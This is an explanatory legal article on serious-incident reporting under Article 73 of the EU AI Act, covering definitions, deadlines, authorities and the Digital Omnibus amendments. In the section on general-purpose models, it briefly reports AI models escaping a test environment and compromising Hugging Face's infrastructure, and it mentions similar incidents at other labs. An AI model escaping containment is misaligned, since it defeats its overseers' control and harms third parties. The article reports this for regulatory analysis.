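# Serious incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU AI Act: definition, deadlines and duties to investigate

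## Who must report serious incidents, and from when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest obligations concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads medical scans. Companies that supply these systems must meet safety requirements before selling them and monitor them afterwards. Article 73 is part of the monitoring requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred, within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the case. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. In brief, a serious incident leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption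 of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft's four aims: to give authorities early warning, hold providers (and to a degree users) accountable, get faults corrected in time, and build public trust through transparency.

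The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It left most of Article 73 unchanged but altered much of the surrounding law, including the dates, the list of products and the authority that receives some of the reports.

### The four basic terms

A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A software firm that sells a CV-screening tool under its own brand is a provider, and would still be one if it gave the tool away. The firm's location does not matter, because the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places AI systems on the Union market.

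A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The employer that buys the CV-screening tool is a deployer. However, a deployer can become a provider. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a company whose recruiting team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, to make an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. That company may have become the provider of a high-risk system, in which case it would have to report serious incidents itself.

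Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment and credit scoring. A provider may still conclude, under conditions in Article 6(3), that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment before marketing the system, and authorities can ask to see it. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Diagnostic software sold as a medical device can qualify. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to mean only a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Most AI systems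 are not high-risk under either test. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites an estimate, made when the Commission drafted the Act, that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

Reports normally go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on the market, in this case AI systems. The responsible authority depends on the system. For a bank's credit-scoring software, Article 74(6) generally assigns the role to the national financial supervisor. For systems that the EU's own institutions use, the authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

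### When the duty begins

Article 73 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date. The Omnibus did postpone Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems and Article 6, the test of which systems are high-risk. These sections now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and the national authorities were late.

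Article 73 has applied since August 2026 to "providers of high-risk AI systems", but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply yet. On one view, nobody therefore has to report anything under Article 73 until the later dates. A 2025 working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the Omnibus was still a proposal, takes this view of the high-risk duties outside the postponed sections. According to the paper, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so those duties may formally apply but have no practical effect. The paper's example is Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. The same logic fits Article 73, which depends on the same classification.

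A contrary reading rests on a change of wording. Before the Omnibus, Article 113 postponed "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027, which was broad enough to cover incident reporting for Annex I products. The new text postpones only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Taken literally, this means incident reporting for those products is no longer delayed and applies from the general date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, follows this reading. It treats Articles 72 (on monitoring after sale) and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of systems under Annex I, Section A, and describes the Omnibus as having brought the obligation forward.

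The first view is stronger. It would be strange if a law meant to give companies more time gave medical device makers a year less without saying so in its recitals. The Commission's publications also point to the later dates. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says that enforcement from 2 August 2026 concerns general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission's FAQ gives the same two dates for the "obligations" regarding high-risk systems, without separating those in Chapter III from the others.

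Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems, adds a further argument. It provides that the Regulation as a whole, and not just Chapter III, applies to operators of systems marketed before the new dates only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Any system on sale today was marketed before those dates. So even if Article 73 is formally in application, Article 111(2) seems to exclude the providers it would otherwise bind. (The provision does call these older systems "high-risk", which sits awkwardly with the claim that no such systems exist yet, but the provider ends up in the same position.)

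Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Council paper predates the final text and is not binding, and the Commission's timeline does not mention Article 73. For planning purposes, a provider should expect to be bound from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A maker of Annex I products that wants to avoid all legal risk would have its reporting procedure ready now.

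### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) will continue to have effect after the new dates arrive. A system that was on the market before the relevant date stays outside the Act's high-risk rules, including incident reporting, as long as its design does not change significantly. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this test applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy, so a provider that lawfully marketed one unit before the date may keep selling units of the same design.

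Suppose that a firm launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The competitor must report serious incidents, but the first firm can keep selling its tool unchanged in 2029 and later with no duty to report under Article 73. The reach of the duty will therefore depend heavily on which software updates count as a significant change in design. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Tech Policy Press described this as a structural gap in the law, which the postponement widens by giving firms more time to market systems under the old rules.

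Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. Components of the EU's large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X, which include border and visa databases, have until 31 December 2030. The Commission's FAQ gives an older cut-off of 2 August 2026 for existing systems, but the amended Regulation prevails.

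### Reports to the AI Office, and products outside Article 73

Some providers will report to Brussels instead of to a national authority. Under the new Article 75(1a), reports go to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, whenever the high-risk system falls within that office's exclusive remit. There are two groups of such systems:

- Systems built on a general-purpose AI model, where the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system.
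- Systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

A model developer that sold a recruitment tool based on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that built the same tool on that developer's model would report to a national authority. Some systems remain under national supervision even when the provider also developed the underlying model: systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The deadlines and the duty to investigate carry over from Article 73 with the necessary adjustments. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is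 situated, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

Article 73 does not apply to products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and cars. Article 2(2) exempts them from nearly all of the Act and leaves the matter to the law of each sector. Section A products, such as medical devices and toys, come under the Act directly, although medical devices and some sectors with their own reporting rules have a narrower reporting duty.

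The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An AI component that stops an industrial robot when a worker comes too close will therefore not fall under Article 73. To avoid a loss of protection, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 73. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will decide how closely they follow Article 73. The Omnibus amendments for civil aviation, by contrast, refer only to the technical requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and not to incident reporting.

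### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society at large. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty applies whether or not the model is used in areas such as recruitment or medical devices, and the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, although providers of models marketed before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has issued a separate template for these reports and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, does not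 treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One concern is that an escape meets the definition of a serious incident only if it causes one of the four listed harms. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes similar incidents at Google and Anthropic and reports legal experts' doubts about how far the EU's powers reach. Even when an incident is reported, the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI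 Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. The Commission was nonetheless questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November 2026, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The standing of the guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template almost eight weeks late, on 26 September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November, particularly examples of overlap with other reporting regimes. The explanatory text of the Omnibus proposal, dated November 2025 and available from the Council of the EU, still listed the guidance as under preparation. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026,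 but none appears to have been published by early December.

The draft therefore remains the best available indication of how the Commission reads Article 73, though it does not bind courts. Parts of it are out of date because the Commission wrote it before proposing the Omnibus. It is based on the duty starting in August 2026 and does not cover the new reporting line to the AI Office or the removal of machinery.

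## What counts as a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- (a) death or serious harm to health
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) a breach of EU-law obligations whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

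The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the definition unchanged. The Act explains few of the definition's terms, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised this. Most of the available detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025).

### Incident and malfunction

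The Act does not define "incident". In the draft, the European Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission advises against distinguishing strictly between the two terms.

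This first threshold is low, since any CV-screening tool will eventually misclassify someone. The software industry's trade association warned in *BSA Calls for Smarter, Streamlined AI Incident Oversight* (2025) that the reporting system would become noisy if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups". But an error that leads to none of the four harms is not reportable, so the warning matters mainly for point (c), where the Act sets no minimum severity.

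A system that causes harm while working exactly as designed is harder to classify. The European Commission's examples of reportable incidents include an electricity system that cuts power to poor areas because it uses a stand-in for household income, and a risk-scoring tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises people's premiums. These systems could both be working as planned. If "incident" covered only unplanned deviations, a provider would have to report harm from variables it included by mistake but not from variables it chose deliberately. The Commission is very unlikely to intend that result, and the final guidance would need a wider description to avoid it.

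### Direct and indirect causes

Under the but-for test proposed by the European Commission, an incident led to a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident. A likely causal link is enough, and it can run through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision as a result, and the patient suffers harm. In another, a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. In a third, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applications.

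AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other financial firms, calls the combination of "likely" and "indirect" causation confusing without quantitative criteria. "Indirect" refers to the number of steps between the fault and the harm, while "likely" refers to how sure the provider must be. AFME has a point about "likely", though, because the draft uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" interchangeably. A 30% chance that a scan error caused an injury might be reasonably likely, but it is not more probable than not.

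Other critics think the test is too simple. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system, one occurrence and one line of causation. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between sellers. Article 73 would not cover that case anyway, because fuel pricing is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. A but-for test can handle a harm that needed two systems, since removing either one would have prevented it, and both providers would have to report. The test fails when the harm would have occurred even with any one system removed, because every provider can then truthfully deny that its system made the difference.

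### Errors by users

The European Commission's draft also adds a limit that is not in Article 3(49). It would treat a system as having caused an incident only when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users.

The two halves of that sentence are consistent only if "unexpected" means "not reasonably foreseeable", since misuse is by definition wrong use. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A hurried radiologist who stops checking the output of a scan-reading tool is making a foreseeable mistake, so the resulting harm counts. If a hospital ran the same tool on images from a veterinary clinic,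 the provider could probably treat the harm as outside the duty.

The choice of word still matters because "reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, whereas a provider could read "unexpected" as requiring it to report only what it actually expected. The exclusion could also hide design faults, such as a confusing screen, that show up as user errors. The EU's Medical Device Regulation deals with this by expressly including use errors due to ergonomic features in its definition of an incident. The draft AI guidance notes this in a footnote but has no equivalent. Under Article 3(13), the duty covers some of the cases of interacting systems that worry Fernández Ashman and colleagues, provided that the interaction was foreseeable.

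### Death and serious harm to health

Death needs no threshold. For serious harm to health, the European Commission adapts a list from EU guidance on medical devices:

- an illness or injury that endangers life
- impairment of a body structure or function, even if only temporary
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
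- a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning
- foetal distress, foetal death or birth defects

Harm can be less severe than the word "serious" suggests and still count. A broken wrist would qualify because it temporarily impairs a body function. Additional unplanned treatment can also be enough if it prevented something worse.

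Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the Act presupposes a measurable threshold of seriousness that developers do not have. The list answers part of that criticism, but its terms are clinical. The company that wrote the software will usually depend on the hospital to recognise a prolonged stay and tell the company about it.

### Disruption of critical infrastructure

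The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on critical entities, which covers assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems that are necessary for an essential service. To count as a serious incident, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's examples of serious disruption are the destruction of key infrastructure, disruption of social and economic activities, and a disruption that might result in an imminent threat to life or physical safety.

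Irreversibility is much harder to satisfy. The draft's signs of it are:

- damage that requires rebuilding, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available
- contamination of water, soil or air
- loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore
- permanent disablement of a critical node, such as a power substation, where repair or replacement takes years
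- loss of a satellite whose replacement typically takes years

Suppose that an AI system managing a power grid misjudges demand and leaves a city without electricity for six hours. Trains stop, shops close and traffic lights fail. The disruption is serious, but point (b) does not apply because engineers can restore the supply, so the disruption is not irreversible. Point (b) would apply if the fault destroyed a large transformer that took two years to replace. If a patient at home died because a ventilator lost power, point (a) would apply instead, although the draft would leave most incidents in this sector to other reporting laws.

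The draft also links point (b) to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. An incident that a company has reported under NIS2 because it severely disrupted services also counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, but only if an AI fault caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. Most outages that companies report under NIS2 are presumably reversible, so they would not qualify.

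### Infringements of fundamental rights

Point (c) is the most disputed part of the definition. The word "serious" appears in points (a), (b) and (d), but not in (c). Read literally, point (c) makes any breach of an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights a serious incident if an AI fault led to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) alone contains dozens of such obligations. On this reading, if a software fault made a recruitment tool keep one rejected applicant's CV a month longer than the GDPR allows, the provider would have to notify the authorities.

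The European Commission would exclude such cases. Under the draft, a provider should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). The draft gives three examples: a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or addresses in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this as a high threshold.

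The Commission's main argument is that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, so point (c) must require the same seriousness as the points around it. Without a filter, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. BSA also wants reporting to focus on serious harms, including cases that "seriously infringe fundamental rights". The argument has some force, because it would be odd if a provider had to report a late deletion but not a citywide blackout.

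But guidance cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes, and the Act's wording favours the wider reading. The legislators wrote "serious" into three of the four points and left it out of one, which looks deliberate. Using the term "serious incident" to narrow its own definition is also circular. The words "large scale" are even more doubtful, because nothing in Article 3(49) refers to the number of people affected. When the legislators wanted to require scale, they said so, as in the definition of widespread infringement in Article 3(61).

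The large-scale requirement is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. The Commission's example of indirect causation, a refused loan, involves one applicant and one decision. The refusal does not harm health, infrastructure or the environment, and hardly harms property, so it could only fall under point (c). Yet a single refusal is not large-scale. The draft presents the example as a way in which AI systems cause "the serious harms specified in Article 3(49)", so it does not illustrate causation alone. In its reply to the consultation, AFME points out that one paragraph requires a large scale while other passages seem to include single incidents, and asks for an objective criterion of what counts as large.

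AFME would cut reporting further than the Commission would. It wants to exempt infringements of fundamental rights that companies must already report under the GDPR, which could leave the financial sector with little to report under point (c). By contrast, *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's reply to a separate consultation on the Omnibus, opposes any weakening of Article 73 and any merger with GDPR breach notifications. It argues that legislators had good reason to include the separate duty and that providers should carry the burden of informing every relevant authority. The reply does not address the large-scale filter, but its emphasis on early warning weighs against waiting until an infringement has affected many people.

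Suppose that police detain an innocent person for two days because a biometric system matched the wrong face, and that the error breached EU data protection rules. The Act's wording requires the provider to report this, but the draft's wording does not, because the interference with liberty, though grave, concerns only one person.

A court could plausibly infer the filter's requirement of some minimum gravity from the term "serious incident" and the purpose of Article 73, but it would have more difficulty finding a requirement of large scale. The European Commission's questionnaire for respondents, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, describes the draft guidance as a working document that does not prejudge the final decision, so the Commission may still change its position. Until the guidance is final, a cautious provider would report a grave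 infringement even if it affected only one person.

Under either reading, someone has to recognise the infringement. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to map all the relevant obligations, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares results across groups of applicants. AFME's reply gives a realistic example in which an update to a general-purpose model introduces a new bias into a recruitment system built on it, and the system starts repeatedly excluding members of a particular group. The recruitment provider changed nothing and would find the fault only by testing for it.

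### Harm to property and the environment

The European Commission treats harm to property as serious mainly when the damage prevents the owner from using the item for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If a fault in an AI safety component damages a lift that cost €80,000, repairs of €3,000 fall below the €4,000 minimum. Repairs of €6,000 exceed it, but the harm is probably still not serious if the lift keeps running.

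Other factors are the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, the permanence of the damage and any knock-on effects. These matter because a percentage does not reflect absolute value. A €10 vase broken beyond repair would meet both the 5% test and the usability test. A footnote in the draft helps to avoid that result by making scale, scope and monetary value relevant to seriousness in general.

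The Act does not define serious environmental harm either. The draft refers to the directives on environmental liability and environmental crime, and takes four factors from the environmental crime directive: the original condition of the environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. Reversibility is only one factor here, whereas point (b) requires the disruption to be irreversible. A chemical spill that kills the fish in a river could therefore be serious even if the river recovers within a few years.

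### Widespread infringement

Article 3(61) defines a second term, "widespread infringement", which matters because it shortens the reporting deadline to two days. It means an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests across borders. The definition contains two geographical tests, which seem to be alternatives, although the text puts neither "and" nor "or" between them:

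- The breach has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated, where the provider or its representative is located, or where the deployer is established if the deployer committed the breach.
- The same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three Member States at the same time, and these cause or are likely to cause such harm.

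Suppose an Irish company updates its CV-screening tool and the new version marks down women. Employers in Germany and Spain use it, and women in both countries lose job opportunities. This satisfies the cross-border test because the breach originated in Ireland and harmed people in two other Member States. If Irish employers use the tool too, the same practice is occurring in three countries at once, which also satisfies the three-country test.

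The European Commission describes collective interests as those a group shares, such as public health, environmental protection and the functioning of democratic institutions. The list does not include equal treatment at work, but it is not exhaustive, and many people share an interest in fair access to jobs.

In the Commission's view, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident. Without that limit, Article 3(61) could extend reporting to events that have not yet hurt anyone, because it includes harm that is merely "likely". Article 73(3) refers to "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" under point (b), as if these were separate things. The Commission's interpretation is still convincing, because Article 73(3) only sets a shorter deadline for the report required by Article 73(1), which, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers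 only serious incidents. The interpretation makes no difference in the Irish example, because discrimination against women in several countries would satisfy point (c) even with the large-scale filter.

### The OECD definition and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a definition of a serious AI incident that is close but not identical to the AI Act's. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the OECD's common reporting framework is meant to be a global benchmark, and the Commission aims to align EU reporting with it where possible.

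| | Article 3(49) of the AI Act | OECD definition of a serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | An event, circumstance or series of events in the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
| Health | Death or serious harm to a person's health | The same, plus serious harm to the health of groups |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
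| Rights | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

The OECD wording avoids some of the difficulties described above. "Use" covers a system that does harm while working as designed, "series of events" covers harm that accumulates, and "one or more AI systems" covers harm from systems interacting. The OECD definition requires a rights violation to be serious, while the Act does not. The Commission's filter brings the Act closer to the OECD definition on this point, but it also requires large scale, whereas a single serious violation is enough under the OECD definition.

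Both definitions leave out near misses. The OECD calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard", but the Act has no reporting category for such events. If a scan-reading tool overlooks a tumour and the physician notices in time, the provider has no serious incident to report, even if the same fault exists in every hospital that uses the tool. Point (c) comes closest to an exception, because a provider can breach a legal obligation without anyone suffering a measurable injury.

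Other reporting systems go further than Article 73. NIS2 covers incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption, even if they haven't caused it, and international aviation rules require investigation of near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation of AI incidents on ten cases. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had done limited damage but could have done severe damage if exploited. It met their criteria because these included a separate test for near misses.

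In the same exercise, Gomez and colleagues considered xAI's Grok chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They judged that each image might be a moderate harm by itself, but that millions together were severe. EU rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Article 3(49) has no such rule, so a provider that assesses each complaint separately may never find one serious enough to report.

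## How fast must a report be made, and to whom?

Article 73 requires providers to report every serious incident immediately. It also sets three outer time limits, which apply to different harms. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus changed none of them.

| Harm | What triggers the duty to report immediately | Outer limit | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident not listed below | The provider establishes a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after awareness | 73(2) |
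| Death of a person | The provider or deployer establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days after awareness | 73(4) |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident (the paragraph has no separate causal trigger) | 2 days after awareness | 73(3) |

Providers cannot wait for the time limits to run out before reporting. If a provider works out on the third day that its scan-reading tool probably caused an injury, it has to report then, and a report on the fourteenth day would be late. Under Article 73(2), the time taken must also reflect the severity of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link between the system and the death.

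A provider may still be unsure of the cause when the deadline arrives. The words "in any event" in Article 73(2) suggest that it must report even if its investigation is unfinished. But a serious incident is by definition one that the AI system led to, so a provider that has ruled out its system has nothing to report. Article 73 has no explicit rule for a provider that cannot yet tell whether its system led to the incident, although the EU's law on medical devices has one for the equivalent case.

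### The medical device model

Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days, and whole phrases of Article 73 match it. It is almost certainly the model, although the Act does not mention it in this connection. The legislators made several changes when they adapted it:

- The 10-day limit for devices covers an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health as well as death. Under the AI Act, an error that leaves a patient paralysed falls under the 15-day limit.
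- The 2-day limit for devices concerns serious public health threats. The AI Act has widespread infringements and infrastructure disruptions instead.
- A device manufacturer must report once a causal relationship is "reasonably possible", which is a lower bar than a reasonable likelihood.
- A device manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal limit. The AI Act has no equivalent.
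- For devices, only the manufacturer's awareness starts the clock.

The last change has caused the most confusion.

### Whose awareness starts the clock

The deadlines in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The Act does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts.

On a broad reading, the reporting period starts as soon as either the provider or the deployer knows of the incident. A provider could then lose part of its time, or even miss a deadline, before it learns what happened. The deployer must inform the provider immediately, which should keep the delay short, but a delay of even one day would use up half of a two-day limit.

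On a narrower reading, the deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer must file the report itself because it cannot reach the provider. Article 73(5) supports this reading because it allows "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" to submit an incomplete report, where the phrase plainly means whichever of the two is reporting. Article 73(4) weighs against it, since it refers to a causal relationship that "the provider or the deployer" has established, without the words "where applicable".

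The European Commission's draft guidance is inconsistent about whose awareness starts the time limit. Its main passage on deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, for all three limits, but an earlier passage on infrastructure counts the two days from when the "provider/deployer" became aware. Only the provider's awareness probably counts, because that reading gives the same phrase the same meaning throughout the article and does not penalise a provider for something it could not know. A provider that wants to be safe would still count from the date when either it or the deployer first became aware.

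### Counting the days

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the general rules on time limits in EU law. It refers to acts of the Council or the Commission, whereas Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act jointly, but in practice EU institutions apply the regulation to joint acts as well.

The first day is the day after someone becomes aware of the incident. Weekends and public holidays count, because Article 73 neither excludes them nor sets its deadlines in working days. Article 79, by contrast, gives companies up to 15 working days to correct a system that breaks the rules. A period ends at midnight at the end of its last day.

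Two further rules can extend a deadline. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must also include at least two working days. If a provider learns of an infrastructure disruption on Friday 10 March 2028, two calendar days end on Sunday 12 March, but the second rule would move the deadline to Tuesday 14 March.

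It is uncertain whether the extensions apply. Article 5 of the 1971 regulation excludes both for actions due "at a specified moment", then deals with actions due within a given number of days after an event, which is how Article 73 sets its deadlines. The better view is that the exclusion does not cover such periods, since otherwise the extensions would rarely protect anyone who has to react to an event. But a provider relying on them would be using a disputed rule to justify delaying a report that was due immediately anyway.

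### A worked example

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under Annex III. The system is not a medical device, and the company first marketed it in January 2028, after the new rules began to apply. An ambulance service uses the system, which ranks a call about a heart attack as minor. The ambulance arrives late, and the caller dies.

The ambulance service identifies the incident on Monday 6 March 2028, and the company learns of it on Tuesday 7 March. The table shows the last day for reporting the death, and what that day would be if the harm were different.

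| Harm | Counting from the deployer's awareness (6 March) | Counting from the provider's awareness (7 March) |
|---|---|---|
| The caller dies (10 days) | Thursday 16 March | Friday 17 March |
| The caller survives with serious injury (15 days) | Tuesday 21 March | Wednesday 22 March |
| A two-day case | Wednesday 8 March | Thursday 9 March |

The two-day deadline could apply if the fault turned out to be discriminatory. For example, if the system gave lower priority to callers with foreign accents in three Member States at once, that could be a widespread infringement.

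These dates are the latest allowed. If the company's engineers open the call log on 7 March and suspect that the ranking contributed to the death, the report is due then, and waiting until 17 March would breach Article 73(4).

The deadline is less clear if the caller survives at first and dies in hospital on 14 March, because the Act has no rule for a harm that gets worse. The 10-day limit for reporting a death would end on 16 March if counted from the deployer's original discovery, or on 24 March if counted from the death. By 24 March, the 15-day limit for the injury would already have expired. The company avoids the problem if it reports the injury promptly and updates the report after the death.

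### Initial reports

Under Article 73(5), a provider "may" submit an incomplete initial report where necessary to report in time, and follow it with a complete one. The European Commission's draft guidance uses "should" instead of "may". Under the draft, if it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible, the provider should submit an initial report.

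The Commission's approach goes further than the Act, because a disruption that proves reversible was never a serious incident under point (b). Since most disruptions are reversible, many of these early reports would concern events that the provider had no duty to report. The approach is still sensible, because a provider that waits and then discovers that a transformer is beyond repair has already missed its deadline, whereas an unnecessary initial report is a relatively small burden.

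Neither the Act nor the draft sets a deadline for the complete report. An authority could receive an incomplete report within two days and then wait months for the rest, with only the provider's general duty to cooperate to rely on to get it sooner.

### The template

Latham & Watkins describe the Commission's draft template as a form for submissions to the competent market surveillance authority.

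Article 73 does not mention a template or list what a report must contain. As the law stands, a provider that sent the information in a letter would probably comply, though authorities will no doubt prefer a common form. A national authority would at least need to know which system is involved, what happened and where, what harm followed, and why the provider suspects the system is linked to it. An initial report could leave the cause open.

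### Which country's authority receives the report

Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the incident occurred, regardless of where they are based, except for systems whose incidents go to the AI Office. If the ambulance service in the example is in Austria and the software company is in Finland, the company reports in Austria.

Reports about lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I normally go to the national authority that already supervises the product. Reports about AI used in law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice go to a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions, under Article 74(8).

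Article 73(1) refers to "authorities" and "Member States" in the plural. An incident that occurs in several countries therefore requires several reports, and no lead authority can receive one report on behalf of the rest. A company whose CV-screening tool discriminates against applicants in Germany, Spain and Ireland could have two days to notify three authorities, possibly in three languages.

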